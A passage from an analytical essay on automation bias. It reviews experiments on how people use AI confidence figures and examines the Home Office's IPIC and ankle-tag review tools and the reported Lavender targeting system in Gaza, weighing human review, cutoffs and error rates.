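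The certainty was useless as a guide, because the researchers had picked claims so that the AI was wrong on half of the high-certainty ones and half of the low-certainty ones. It was also hard to interpret, as when a verdict of "False" came with a certainty of 31 per cent, which as a probability would mean that the claim was more likely true than not. Participants still used the AI's prediction far more often when it was right (73.4 per cent) than when it was wrong (35.7 per cent), probably because most of them read the documents. They named the documents as a basis for 67.8 per cent of their decisions and the certainty for 31 per cent. The main weakness is the small number of claims. Each claim had a fixed certainty, so the 16-point difference is between one set of four claims and another, and people may have found the first set more believable for other reasons.

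### Why the extra information often doesn't help

People seem to get less help from a confidence figure than they could, given how well it separates right answers from wrong ones. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave ten visual puzzles each to 100 people in five groups of 20. People without help solved 24.6 per cent. Those who saw an AI's answers solved between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent, depending on what else they saw, while copying the AI every time would have scored 60 per cent. The group that also saw the AI's probabilities for each option scored highest, but the differences between the AI-assisted groups could easily be chance. In a second experiment, 80 people answered logic questions from an American law-school admission test. Those who saw probabilities scored 47 per cent, against 48.5 per cent for those who saw only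 the AI's answer and 72.5 per cent for those who also read an explanation written by the AI.

Cohen and colleagues also calculated how a simple cutoff would have performed on the visual puzzles. Their rule accepted the AI's answer whenever its top option was far enough ahead of the second, and otherwise kept the participant's answer. It would have scored 69.5 per cent, nine percentage points more than the same participants scored when they saw the same probabilities. This favours cutoffs, because a fixed rule made better use of the numbers than people did. But the researchers calculated the score from existing answers to a small set of selected puzzles, and nobody has tried the rule on new participants.

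Wording can also convey confidence without a number. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) showed 210 people recordings of a game in which one player describes a puzzle piece and an AI picks and places it. The player cannot see the AI's board. The AI had chosen the right piece only about 36 per cent of the time, but its messages sounded sure. Participants took the player's role and decided whether to accept each move, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction.

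Some groups read a more precise description of the chosen piece, and some also read an expression of doubt on certain moves. One group saw doubts only on wrong moves, which the researchers identified using the correct answers. Another saw a doubt wherever the AI's measured uncertainty exceeded a cutoff. The table applies each group's acceptance rates to 100 moves, of which 36 are right and 64 wrong.

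| What participants saw | Right moves accepted (of 36) | Wrong moves accepted (of 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 28 | 50 |
| Precise description | 28 | 37 |
| Description, with doubt on wrong moves only | 27 | 23 |
| Description, with doubt where the AI was uncertain | 22 | 32 |
| Original message, with the board visible | 23 | 19 |

People who read only the original messages accepted right and wrong moves at almost the same rate. Well-placed doubts helped a great deal, but placing them required knowing the answers in advance. When the doubts were based on the AI's own uncertainty, people accepted about four fewer wrong moves than with the description alone, but also about seven fewer right ones, though differences of that size could be chance. On these moves, the AI's uncertainty was no better than chance at identifying its mistakes. Participants became more cautious wherever a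 doubt appeared, and they had no way to tell a useful doubt from a useless one.

### Accusations people resisted and figures they ignored

High confidence does not always persuade people. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, found that people resisted when an AI accused someone of lying. Their 373 participants each read ten accounts of events such as car accidents and operations, and rated each one on a 100-point slider from lie to truth. A fictitious AI had already rated each account on the same scale, further from the middle when it was more confident. The researchers told some participants that the AI was 89 per cent accurate and others that it was 54 per cent accurate, and made sure its judgements matched the stated accuracy.

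When the AI called an account a lie, participants rated it on average 19 points closer to the truth than the AI had, but when it called an account true, they moved only 5 points towards a lie. The more confident the AI was that an account was a lie, the further participants moved from its rating. These adjustments made their judgements less accurate. Loconte and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a true account gets a higher truth rating than a false one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The more accurate AI scored 0.90, while the people who had seen its judgements scored 0.76. The researchers suggest that people overrate their own ability to spot lies and are reluctant to call someone a liar.

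The slider may explain part of the pattern. Someone who ignores the AI and leaves every slider near the middle will be about 5 points from a hesitant accusation and about 45 from a very confident one, so the experiment doesn't prove that confidence itself put people off. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain this way. Someone who moved every AI judgement towards the middle by the same proportion would keep the AI's ranking of the accounts, and so its score of 0.90. Participants must often have ranked the accounts differently, and usually less accurately.

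It's uncertain how far this reluctance carries over to real accusations. Participants got no reward for being right, and the researchers told them nothing about what would happen to a person judged to be lying. They also saw the AI's output automatically, whereas a detective requests a face search. Loconte and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment in which people who chose to consult a lie-detection algorithm were more likely to follow it when it classified a statement as a lie than people who saw its output automatically. However, the people who chose to consult it may already have been suspicious.

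Trivia players in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) mostly ignored the AIs' confidence figures and did very well. The study followed 23 experienced players through a tournament in which their teams made 1,440 decisions about whether to adopt an AI's answer. Each team agreed on its own answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with confidence figures and explanations, and then settled on a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8 per cent of the time and their final answers 81.7 per cent. Copying the better of the two AI answers every time would have reached only 77.6 per cent.

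Confidence did not strongly predict whether teams switched to an AI's answer. One of the researchers watched the recordings and noted what players cited when they revised their guesses. Agreement between the AIs accounted for 54.8 per cent of decisions, the players' own knowledge for 35 per cent and confidence figures for only 2.2 per cent. When players did rely on the figures, they were right barely half the time. They had good reason to be wary of them, because the 16 AIs in the tournament came from different builders and a 90 from one did not mean the same as a 90 from another. The study was observational and the group small, however, and a figure can sway people who never mention it.

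The trivia and income results can be reconciled, because in both experiments people found out how often the AI was right as they went along. People followed the confidence figures in the income experiment, which were accurate, but players in the trivia tournament learned to rely on other information because the figures they saw were poor. Poelitz and colleagues cite an earlier experiment that fits this account, in which the accuracy people observed affected their acceptance more than the confidence the AI stated. Participants in the fact-checking study saw only eight claims, too few to discover that the stated certainty was worthless, and they seem to have given it some weight.

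### Advice that comes only some of the time

A system can also hide its confidence and give advice only when its confidence score clears a cutoff. Users might then see its advice as more certain than the same advice from a system that always answers. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) studied how 455 people responded when a system sometimes gave no advice as they made eight financial choices, on matters such as credit cards and retirement saving.

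One group received AI advice on every choice. The other saw the message "No advice available" in place of advice on two of the middle four choices. The researchers told this second group that the AI gave advice when its input was likely to be useful, but they picked those two choices at random. The experiment therefore tests how people react to selective advice, not whether withholding advice works when a system is unsure. The main measure came from the last two choices, on which both groups received the same kind of advice.

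The 115 people who rated their own financial skill highest, whom the researchers call experts, accepted this later advice 53.3 per cent of the time if they had experienced silence and 38.2 per cent if they had not. Everyone else accepted it less often after silence (68.1 against 73.4 per cent), but that difference could be due to chance. Silence seems mainly to have kept the experts' acceptance rate from declining. On questions they had first answered wrongly, experts who always received advice accepted it 56.7 per cent of the time early in the session and 41.4 per cent later. Among experts who had experienced silence, the rate did not fall: it was 60.6 per cent early and 67.2 per cent later.

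The study found no evidence that rarer advice seemed more certain. For the last two choices, participants' average confidence in the AI's recommendations was 68 out of 100 in the group that had experienced silence and 71 in the group that had not. Experts' confidence did not rise significantly compared with other people's either, although a sample this size could miss a modest increase.

Wolczynski and colleagues think silence spared the experts effort, since those who experienced it reported about a fifth less mental burden. But they estimate that the lower burden raised acceptance by only 2.3 percentage points, well short of the 15-point gap. Another possible reason is that the advice irritated confident people in the comparison group. Where the other group got silence, they got a recommendation to choose a different option, even if their first choice had been a good one. The researchers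 found no sign that experts who met more disagreement accepted less advice later, but they checked this with just 55 people. All the advice was sound, so the experiment can't show whether silence makes people more willing to accept bad advice.

### Targets, backlogs and permission

None of these experiments gave participants a target to meet or a backlog to clear. In the fact-checking study, participants who chose "Do more research" had to answer one extra question but did not have to do the research. In an office, the same choice would add to the person's workload. Acceptance of high-certainty verdicts might well be higher there than 62.6 per cent, but the experiment gives no basis for estimating by how much.

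The AI in these experiments also made mistakes much more often than would most software that an organisation keeps using. It was wrong on half of the claims in the fact-checking study, four in ten of the visual puzzles and nearly two-thirds of the recorded moves. Such frequent errors give people a reason to keep checking. A clerk whose software misreads one invoice in 40 may check dozens without finding a mistake, and automation bias could be considerably stronger in that setting.

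Repeated use lasted about 15 minutes in the financial experiment and about two hours in the trivia sessions. Even in 15 minutes, self-rated experts became less willing to take good advice. Tired staff might therefore ignore a machine, but the effect would depend on the default. Ignoring the machine here left participants' own first choice in place, whereas in a default-accept design it would have let the machine's answer stand.

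The experiments show even less about permission. The researchers had given participants the decision, so participants were entitled to accept any advice. No study kept the confidence score the same while varying who was allowed to act on it, so none can show whether a high score leads people to believe they have permission. Some groups in the income experiment came closer, because they handed over decisions without seeing the AI's answer, but the researchers had offered them that option.

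The trivia tournament separated advice from permission more clearly. In one part of the game, an AI could answer questions by itself, at its team's risk, unless the team muted it. A muted AI still offered suggestions in the other part, so a team could withdraw the AI's permission to act and keep using its advice. One team asked to mute its AI for the rest of the game immediately after it answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence when the answer was Christ. An AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of muting. The researchers estimated that 73 per cent of the decisions to mute came later than they should have, often after the AI had already lost points for its team.

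## The British immigration tool that asks for reasons only when staff say no

Caseworkers at the Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, face a backlog, which the experiments lacked. In *An inspection of Home Office management of contact with migrants*, Tuckett (2026) reports 412,191 known people without immigration status in August 2024. Just under half had an open application or appeal, which left 210,265 against whom the Home Office could potentially act. To find the next case to work on, staff use a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which searches the ministry's records and recommends people for particular actions.

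IPIC applies rules developed by the Home Office and does not learn from past cases. It shows a caseworker that somebody is recommended for an action, but gives no probability like the 93 per cent in Jacksonville. If staff accept these recommendations too readily, something other than a confidence figure must be the cause, perhaps the word "recommended", the workload or the design of the form.

### From a rule to a recommendation

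*Decision notice* (2024), from the Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection and freedom of information in Britain, quotes the Home Office's account of the tool. According to that account, each rule includes people who meet certain conditions and excludes people who meet others. The Home Office keeps the conditions secret, but a made-up rule might include everyone whose last application failed, exclude anyone with an open appeal, and recommend the rest for return to their home country. Managers can narrow the results to suit current priorities, and staff receive them in order of priority. A caseworker then accepts the recommended action as appropriate or rejects it as inappropriate.

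A rule like this depends on the accuracy of the records it searches. Inspectors sampled people whom the Home Office had recorded as being on immigration bail, which means living in the community under conditions such as regular reporting, and found that a quarter of them were not on bail. A rule that searched for people on bail would have recommended them along with everyone else, and nothing on the screen would have marked their cases as doubtful. Staff would have had to look beyond the record to notice the mistake.

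The Home Office and its critics disagree about how much influence IPIC has on decisions. The Home Office told the ICO that the tool only recommends which case a caseworker should take up next. But the Home Office defines accepting a recommendation as judging that an action is appropriate for a particular person, which goes beyond choosing the order of cases. In its complaint about the tool, the campaign group Privacy International (2025) examines rules for digital reporting, for preparing people's return, and for failed applications to the EU Settlement Scheme, which allowed EU citizens to stay in Britain after Brexit.

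Digital reporting is a bail condition that requires someone to respond regularly to a text message or email. In 2023 the Home Office said it did not use IPIC to decide bail conditions. But Tuckett describes a team that uses IPIC to find candidates for digital reporting, based on factors such as their risk of causing harm and whether the Home Office can remove them. The two accounts are compatible only if choosing whom to consider is not part of the decision. A recommendation for digital reporting is much less serious than one for return, and it may well help the person, because the alternative can be regular trips to a reporting centre.

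### Unequal effort

A caseworker who accepts a recommendation doesn't have to explain why, but one who rejects it must choose a reason from a list. A rejection also stays open to change for longer than an acceptance. Both details come from Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment*, an analysis of training materials the group obtained after a year of freedom of information requests. It argues that officials with targets and backlogs will approve recommendations without much thought because rejecting them takes more work.

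Choosing a reason takes little time, however. Suppose a caseworker receives 60 recommendations a day, six of them wrong. If checking a file takes eight minutes and choosing a reason takes one, checking every file takes 480 minutes and explaining the six rejections adds six. Accepting all 60 unread might take half an hour. The caseworker saves far more time by not reading the files than by avoiding the list of reasons, and would be tempted to skip the reading even if the form had the same requirements for accepting and rejecting.

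A hurried caseworker who has only skimmed a file probably hasn't found a reason to reject the recommendation, and so can't easily fill in the form. Neither can one who has read the whole file and feels uneasy about it, but can't match the unease to anything on the list. Accepting requires no reason, so both end up accepting. If the form asked for a reason only when staff accepted, both would end up rejecting the recommendation instead.

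Whether that would be better depends on the action. If a caseworker wrongly rejects a recommendation to prepare someone's return, the person stays in the caseload and the Home Office can look at the case again. If the caseworker wrongly accepts it, the person may face detention or removal. Under the cost formula in the first section, a decision that risks the worse mistake needs stronger grounds, so caseworkers should have to give more justification for accepting this recommendation than for rejecting it. If a recommendation would spare a sick person a journey to a reporting centre, wrongly rejecting it could be the worse mistake, so a single form for all actions can't suit both cases.

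The different time limits are harder to interpret. Privacy International includes them among the features that push staff towards acceptance, but they might make some staff more willing to reject, because a choice people can take back often feels safer. A caseworker who wrongly accepts a recommendation does have less time to correct the entry than one who wrongly rejects it.

Accepting a recommendation may not be easier overall. The Home Office points out that accepting one doesn't make the action happen, because staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. Rejecting a recommendation may finish the matter in a minute, while accepting it creates more work. Entering the action gives staff another chance to notice a mistake, but only if they treat it as a new decision rather than as typing up one already made. How they treat it probably depends on whether the same person does both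 steps and on what managers measure.

### The Home Office's reply

The Home Office says a person reviews every recommendation that leads to a decision affecting a migrant, that it encourages staff to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that it sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. It also says the reasons staff give for rejecting recommendations help it correct the rules.

The absence of acceptance targets counts in the tool's favour, since a quota would have made the review close to meaningless. But a manager who counts completed cases or returns still rewards acceptance indirectly, because rejected recommendations produce neither. Privacy International refers to "punishing targets" but does not specify them in its analysis, so it's unclear how strong the pressure to accept is.

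Collecting reasons for rejections is also sensible. If 40 caseworkers reject the same recommendation because the person has already left the country, somebody can add a condition to the rule. But the Home Office gets no explanation for the recommendations that staff accept, which include all the mistakes they missed. Asking for a short reason in a random sample of acceptances would provide some of that information with little extra work. Staff would also have a stronger incentive to read the file if they knew they might have to explain any acceptance.

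### What data could settle it

An acceptance rate alone can't distinguish careful staff from careless ones. The table shows four invented offices, each with 1,000 recommendations. For simplicity, staff reject only wrong recommendations.

| Wrong recommendations | Share of them that staff catch | Acceptance rate | Wrong cases among those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 96% | 10 of 960 (1%) |
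| 50 | 20% | 99% | 40 of 990 (4%) |
| 200 | 80% | 84% | 40 of 840 (5%) |
| 200 | 20% | 96% | 160 of 960 (17%) |

The first and last offices both accept 96 per cent of recommendations, but the first, with good rules and careful staff, lets through 10 mistakes, while the last, with poor rules and careless staff, lets through 160. To tell them apart, someone would have to re-decide a sample of accepted cases, ideally without knowing what IPIC had recommended.

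Time per case would help too. If a file takes several minutes to read and staff accept most recommendations within 20 seconds, they can't be reading the files. Longer times would prove less, because a caseworker might leave a file open while doing something else. The Home Office could test the form by requiring reasons for both acceptances and rejections in some teams and only for rejections in others, then comparing how many wrong recommendations each group accepted.

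The Home Office does not appear to have published IPIC's acceptance rate, the time staff spend on each case or the error rate among accepted cases. It told the person who requested the information that it checks all its data and rules every year by taking a random sample from a rule or feature. These checks could reveal a faulty rule, but they don't measure how carefully staff apply the rules.

The closest published figures concern digital reporting. They cover decisions on referrals, made after staff had already picked people out with IPIC, so they don't show how many of the tool's own recommendations staff accepted. According to Tuckett, the team that uses IPIC to find candidates put forward 462 people itself in 2024, and accepted 310 and rejected 152 of them. That 67 per cent acceptance rate hardly looks like rubber-stamping, and it is slightly lower than the 70 per cent for people whom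 other parts of the Home Office referred. Common reasons for rejecting referrals included missing contact details and details that belonged to a relative or a lawyer, both of which a caseworker can spot without considering whether digital reporting suits the person.

### A harm score for ankle tags

The second tool in the complaint does use a score. Since August 2021 the law has required the Home Office to electronically monitor foreign nationals on immigration bail who face deportation, unless this is impractical or would breach their human rights. Nearly all the people it monitors have criminal convictions. Most wear a GPS ankle tag that records their position every minute. Others carry a device that prompts them to scan their fingerprints at random times. The law sets no time limit on monitoring, so the main protection against needless tagging is a regular review of whether it is still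 necessary and proportionate.

The Home Office introduced the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool for these reviews. According to the complaint, as reported in Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, the tool gives each person a harm score, which determines the minimum time they must wear the ankle tag. It then recommends either keeping the tag or moving to the fingerprint device. Staff used it in 1,768 reviews over 80 days in the summer of 2023, or about 22 a day.

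The harm score, a risk rating, has more direct consequences than an IPIC recommendation. Home Office guidance sets minimum periods that range from four months to "indefinitely", depending on the person's offences, sentence, risk of harm and record of keeping to bail conditions. If someone's minimum is a year and reviews take place every four months, the official can't move them to the other device at the first two reviews merely because the tag no longer seems necessary. The guidance allows an earlier change only if a review finds a human-rights reason for it. For a person whose minimum is indefinite, that restriction never ends. An official still signs each review, but the score has already determined most of the decision.

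Some of the information behind these decisions is poor. Tuckett reports that in late 2024, after a change of contractor, staff struggled to tell whether an apparent breach was deliberate, accidental or caused by faulty equipment. Because the minimum period depends partly on compliance, a broken tag could count against the person wearing it. In March 2024 a tribunal considered the case of a person whose tag had sent no GPS signal for six months. It found that the Home Office had not carried out reviews as its own policy required, and that making the person wear the tag was "essentially pointless".

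It is disputed whether the Home Office has stopped using the review tool. Stopping might not change much for people who wear tags, because the guidance still contained minimum periods in January 2025, and these bind officials whether they appear in a table or on a screen. The minimum periods have a better claim to be authorised than the police's use of the 93 per cent match, because the Home Office adopted them openly as policy and people can challenge them in court. A person can't effectively challenge a harm score without knowing that it exists or how the tool produced it.

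### What the regulator has decided

The ICO has already ruled on IPIC once, in November 2024, but on a narrower question. Someone had asked the Home Office for its training materials and other documents, and complained when it withheld parts of them. The Home Office argued that people who knew how it ranked cases could arrange to be ranked low. The requester replied that knowing what a tool recommends is not enough to manipulate the result, because a person would also need to know how each factor is weighted and be able to change those factors. The ICO allowed the Home Office to withhold the remaining passages.

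In doing so, the regulator accepted the Home Office's account that IPIC is not an automated decision-making tool, which it considered evident from the user guides. Privacy International drew almost the opposite conclusion from disclosed training materials. Both conclusions have some basis, because instructions like these can show that a person must click "accept" before anything happens and must give a reason to reject, but not whether the person reads the file first. The regulator didn't need to find out, because it was deciding whether the Home Office could withhold documents, not whether its use of the tool was lawful.

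Privacy International raised the second question in a complaint to the ICO on 18 August 2025. It argues that the Home Office uses both tools in ways that limit human involvement, and that "design nudges" encourage staff to accept recommendations with little scrutiny. Limited involvement matters in law only if it is not meaningful. The group also objects that migrants get no proper explanation of how the tools use their data, which can include their health, family relationships and possibly GPS records. That objection would apply even if caseworkers read every file. The group estimates that the tools have probably produced recommendations about tens of thousands of people, and it wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in them for immigration enforcement.

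Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating, but there is no sign of a decision yet. The ICO had already issued the Home Office an enforcement notice and a warning in March 2024, more than two months after the end of a trial that put GPS tags on asylum seekers. It acted after an earlier complaint from Privacy International, because the Home Office had failed to assess the risks to the asylum seekers' privacy.

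## Target ratings in Gaza and approval given in advance

The Home Office's harm score could determine how long a person wore an ankle tag. Israeli intelligence officers say the Israeli military used a rating system called Lavender for a much graver decision, which people to kill in Gaza. Abraham (2024) reported their account in *‘Lavender’*, for +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli sister publications.

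The investigation rests on six unnamed officers. All served in the war that followed Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023 and said they had worked directly with AI that generated targets. The military denies much of what they say. Meyer (2024) warned in *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, a Fortune newsletter, that the magazine could not verify their accounts, and outsiders still can't.

### How the officers say Lavender worked

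In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to have someone killed at home first had to cross-check evidence that the target was a senior operative, and find out where he lived and when he was there. This was slow, but the list of such targets held only a few dozen people. After 7 October, the officers say, the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target, whatever his rank. It didn't know who the junior members were, because it had not routinely tracked them.

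To find militants, the Israeli military used Lavender, which rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the legal researcher Woodcock and the computer scientist Rehak describe the method as positive-unlabelled learning. Developers start with a few confirmed militants and a much larger group of people whose status is unknown. The software finds features that the confirmed militants share and rates everyone else by how closely they resemble them. A 2021 book by the head of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, suggests that such features might include belonging to a chat group with a known militant and often changing phones or addresses.

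A likeness rating of this kind is not a calibrated probability. The large group contains both civilians and undiscovered militants, so no one can tell from the training data alone how many people rated 80 are civilians. To work that out, someone would have to estimate how common militants are and assume that the confirmed ones are typical of the rest. That assumption looks doubtful if the army had mostly tracked senior operatives and now wanted junior ones.

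One officer who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the examples of "Hamas operatives" included civil defence workers. He thought this made the software more likely to pick out civilians, because it had learned from people who communicated as civilians do.

### A sample, then a general approval

The officers say Lavender was only an aid at first. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then gave general approval to adopt its lists. Officers no longer had to look at the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone, and their superiors expected them to treat its selections more or less as orders.

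Staff also came to check individual targets less thoroughly. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that they at first made sure the machine had not made a mistake, but later checked only that the target was a man, since the armed groups' military wings have no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens a day, and felt that he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". If the target was male, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to a check on expected civilian deaths.

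This check could catch a woman marked by mistake but not a man. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. Anyone checking such a target would have heard a male voice and let the mistake stand.

Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people at its peak. Reviewing all of them at 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, or just over ten hours for each of 20 officers. At half an hour each, the reviews would take 18,500 hours, or nearly three weeks for 100 analysts working ten hours a day. That is a lot of work in a war, but not obviously beyond a large intelligence service. B.'s own figures also suggest that the checks took up little of his time, since 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each come to 20 minutes.

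### What the 90 per cent left out

Checking a random sample is a sensible way to learn how often a system is wrong. If staff checked 300 people and found that 90 per cent were correctly marked, the true figure for the list they sampled would probably be within three or four percentage points of that. With an error rate of 10 per cent, 37,000 names would include 3,700 people wrongly marked. As with the misread invoices in the first section, the average could not show which names were wrong. Officers were relying on the accuracy of the list as a whole instead of judging each person individually. One source said that, even without being sure about a target, "you know that statistically it's fine".

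The 3,700 is an illustration, not a count of deaths, because nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked. It also leaves out everyone else in the building. The officers say the army usually bombed junior targets at home, with unguided bombs, and in the first weeks allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each target. Those deaths did not count as errors if Lavender had identified the target correctly.

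It's also unclear what the checkers counted as a correct identification. Abraham says the sample tested whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's civil government. A police officer could be affiliated with Hamas without belonging to its military wing. B. understood the 10 per cent to be people outside the military wing, which would be a stricter test. If the checkers tested only for affiliation, the share of lawful targets may have been well below 90 per cent.

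B. nevertheless defended the method, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a serious argument, since grief and anger do impair judgement, and no published error rate exists for the older process to compare with Lavender's. But an analyst who reads the evidence on one man might notice that his phone has changed hands, and under the reported procedure nobody checked for this. Another officer argued that junior militants weren't worth an analyst's time and that the army had to live with the mistakes. His argument is about how to use analysts' time, and it would apply to any error rate the army would tolerate.

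### A cutoff that moved with demand

The 90 per cent figure could be accurate only for people selected in the same way as the sample, and the officers say the selection kept changing. On days when too few people had a high enough rating, B. said, "we attacked at a lower threshold". His superiors shouted at the staff to bring them more targets. With a lower cutoff, the software began to return police and civil defence workers, who in B.'s view posed little danger to soldiers and weren't worth the bombs.

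The invented figures below show why a sample taken at one cutoff says little about people added at a lower one.

| Rating | People | Militants among them | Wrongly marked in this band | Wrongly marked on the whole list if it stops here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 5% | 5% |
| 80–89 | 10,000 | 8,500 | 15% | 10% |
| 70–79 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 40% | 20% |

Suppose staff sample the list when the cutoff is 80 and find it 90 per cent accurate. If the cutoff then drops to 70 and the whole list becomes 80 per cent accurate, only 60 per cent of the newly added people are militants. Officers who still assume 90 per cent accuracy will badly overestimate the evidence against those people. The peak of 37,000 may reflect a lower cutoff than the one used for the sample, in which case 3,700 is too low an estimate of the people wrongly listed.

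Under the cost formula in the first section, the cutoff should fall if wrong strikes become less harmful or missed strikes become more harmful. One officer said that the list of people to track grew when ground troops entered Gaza and fewer civilians remained in the north, which is at least the kind of change that could justify a lower cutoff. Running out of targets for a day does not justify lowering it. If anything, the cutoff should rise once the army has attacked the people it considers most dangerous, because those who remain are less important targets.

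The demand for targets reached the top of the government. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, an opinion article by Ben Daniel (2026), cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about two days into the war. When the chief of staff reported that the army had struck 1,500 targets, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it hadn't struck 5,000. The chief of staff answered that the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. By 10 November the army said it had attacked 15,000. That total includes buildings, for which the army had a separate system called The Gospel, so it doesn't show how much Lavender contributed. But it is consistent with the officers' description of the pressure they were under.

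Fairly junior people made some of the decisions about whom to pursue. The army used another program, "Where's Daddy?", to alert officers when a marked person entered his home. One source said that he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Looking back, he called it "a serious decision".

The number of civilians officers were allowed to kill along with a junior target also changed. B. said it fell from 15 to five after the first week, which made it hard to attack when a whole family was at home, and that the army then raised it again. American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan also used numerical limits, but an American general told a defence magazine that the limit for a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero.

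### What the law requires for each person

The laws of war let an army attack members of an organised armed group and civilians who are directly taking part in hostilities. Attackers must distinguish these people from other civilians, do everything feasible to verify that a target is lawful, and take feasible precautions to limit harm to civilians. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots points out that attackers must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt.

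A movable cutoff can't determine whether someone is a lawful target. A man rated 75 is below the cutoff when it is 80 and above it when it is 70, though he has done nothing different. Lowering the cutoff extended the approval to people nobody had assessed, much as the Patriot computer's broad definition of a missile had widened what its crews could shoot at.

In a September 2024 assessment of Lavender, Human Rights Watch argued that the ratings reverse the presumption of civilian status because they assign suspicion to a whole population. It concluded that acting on them without enough scrutiny or other information, and harming civilians as a result, would violate the laws of war and could amount to war crimes. The conclusion is conditional because it couldn't document when or where the army used the tools, or how far the army combined them with other intelligence.

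The law doesn't set a maximum error rate, and what is "feasible" depends on the circumstances. An army under attack can't investigate each enemy as a court would. The military can therefore make some case for quick checks, but a weaker one for a check that could not detect the most common known mistake. Someone senior reportedly approved the lists, but that doesn't help the military's case much. Commanders may accept some incidental civilian deaths if these aren't excessive, but approving a list with a civilian's name on it doesn't make him a lawful target.

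*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary by Noah Sylvia, a research fellow at the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that machine learning could make targeting more accurate if the confidence cutoff is high and analysts understand how the system reached its result. Even when the system rates an identification as nearly certain, Sylvia wants analysts to corroborate it with other intelligence, such as phone signals or human sources. He warns that a low cutoff could produce an "effectively indiscriminate" campaign. He also stresses that the facts remain disputed without access to the army's systems, though he thinks the number of strikes makes it less likely that people thoroughly analysed each target.

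### The military's denial

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute accounts of what the system is and how officers used it. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The procedures also call for assessing the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually, and the IDF says it does not make these assessments by category.

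Much of this describes what the rules require, while the officers describe what they did. Both could be accurate if staff worked under a looser instruction than the written directives. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), published on the legal blog Opinio Juris, notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

The denial of any attempt at prediction is harder to reconcile with a talk that the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200 gave at Tel Aviv University in February 2023. He described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists", which he said the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. He explained that his staff ranked the results and set a threshold, and he emphasised that people made the final decisions. Human Rights Watch believes the tool was either Lavender or something built on the same technology. The talk is the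 best evidence for the ratings and the cutoff, because a serving officer gave it before the war and it doesn't depend on the six sources. It isn't evidence of how carefully anyone checked the results once the war had started.

The six officers' accounts also leave the period of mass use uncertain. One said the heavy bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two, and that the army then stopped it mainly to save munitions. But the general approval reportedly came about two weeks into the war, and another source said the tracking list expanded to everyone marked by Lavender some weeks later. The officers may have worked in different units and seen different things. If the first officer is right, the army may have applied the blanket approval for a much shorter time than the rest of the investigation implies.

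### Testimony and research since 2024

No court or official inquiry appears to have examined Lavender's ratings, cutoffs or review times. The main new evidence is *NAZA*, a documentary that premiered in September 2026 and is named after the army's acronym for collateral damage. Its directors say they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years (Abraham and Szor, *‘NAZA’*, 2026). The witnesses describe AI systems that identified suspected low-ranking Hamas members as potential targets, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026).

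Twenty-four witnesses are more persuasive than six, but the two groups may well overlap, because Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation, and he and Szor had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles. The witnesses are still anonymous.

The IDF rejected the film's allegations the day after the premiere and said that nobody could verify whether the witnesses had served in the army. In a fuller rebuttal on 1 October, it now referred to uncorroborated testimony from junior intelligence personnel, according to i24NEWS's *The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts* (2026), though it may only have been repeating how the film presents the witnesses. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the IDF denied letting AI select targets or ignoring the results of strikes. Ben Kimon's Hebrew report says the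 IDF denied that AI ever chose targets *independently*, which is compatible with the 2024 account, in which an officer approved each strike after 20 seconds. Human Rights Watch also says that Lavender is not an autonomous weapon. The dispute is about whether the officer's approval involved any judgement about the target.

Academic work has added legal analysis but little new evidence about Lavender's error rate. Woodcock and Rehak argue in a June 2026 paper that using Lavender leads to systematic violations of humanitarian law, and they credit journalists for what they know about the data behind it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), a paper on AI and authoritarianism, lists the 10 per cent error margin and loose definitions of a target among the features that increase the army's power to use force. Neither paper offers a second measurement of the error rate, so readers who see the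 figure in several papers could easily think it better established than it is.

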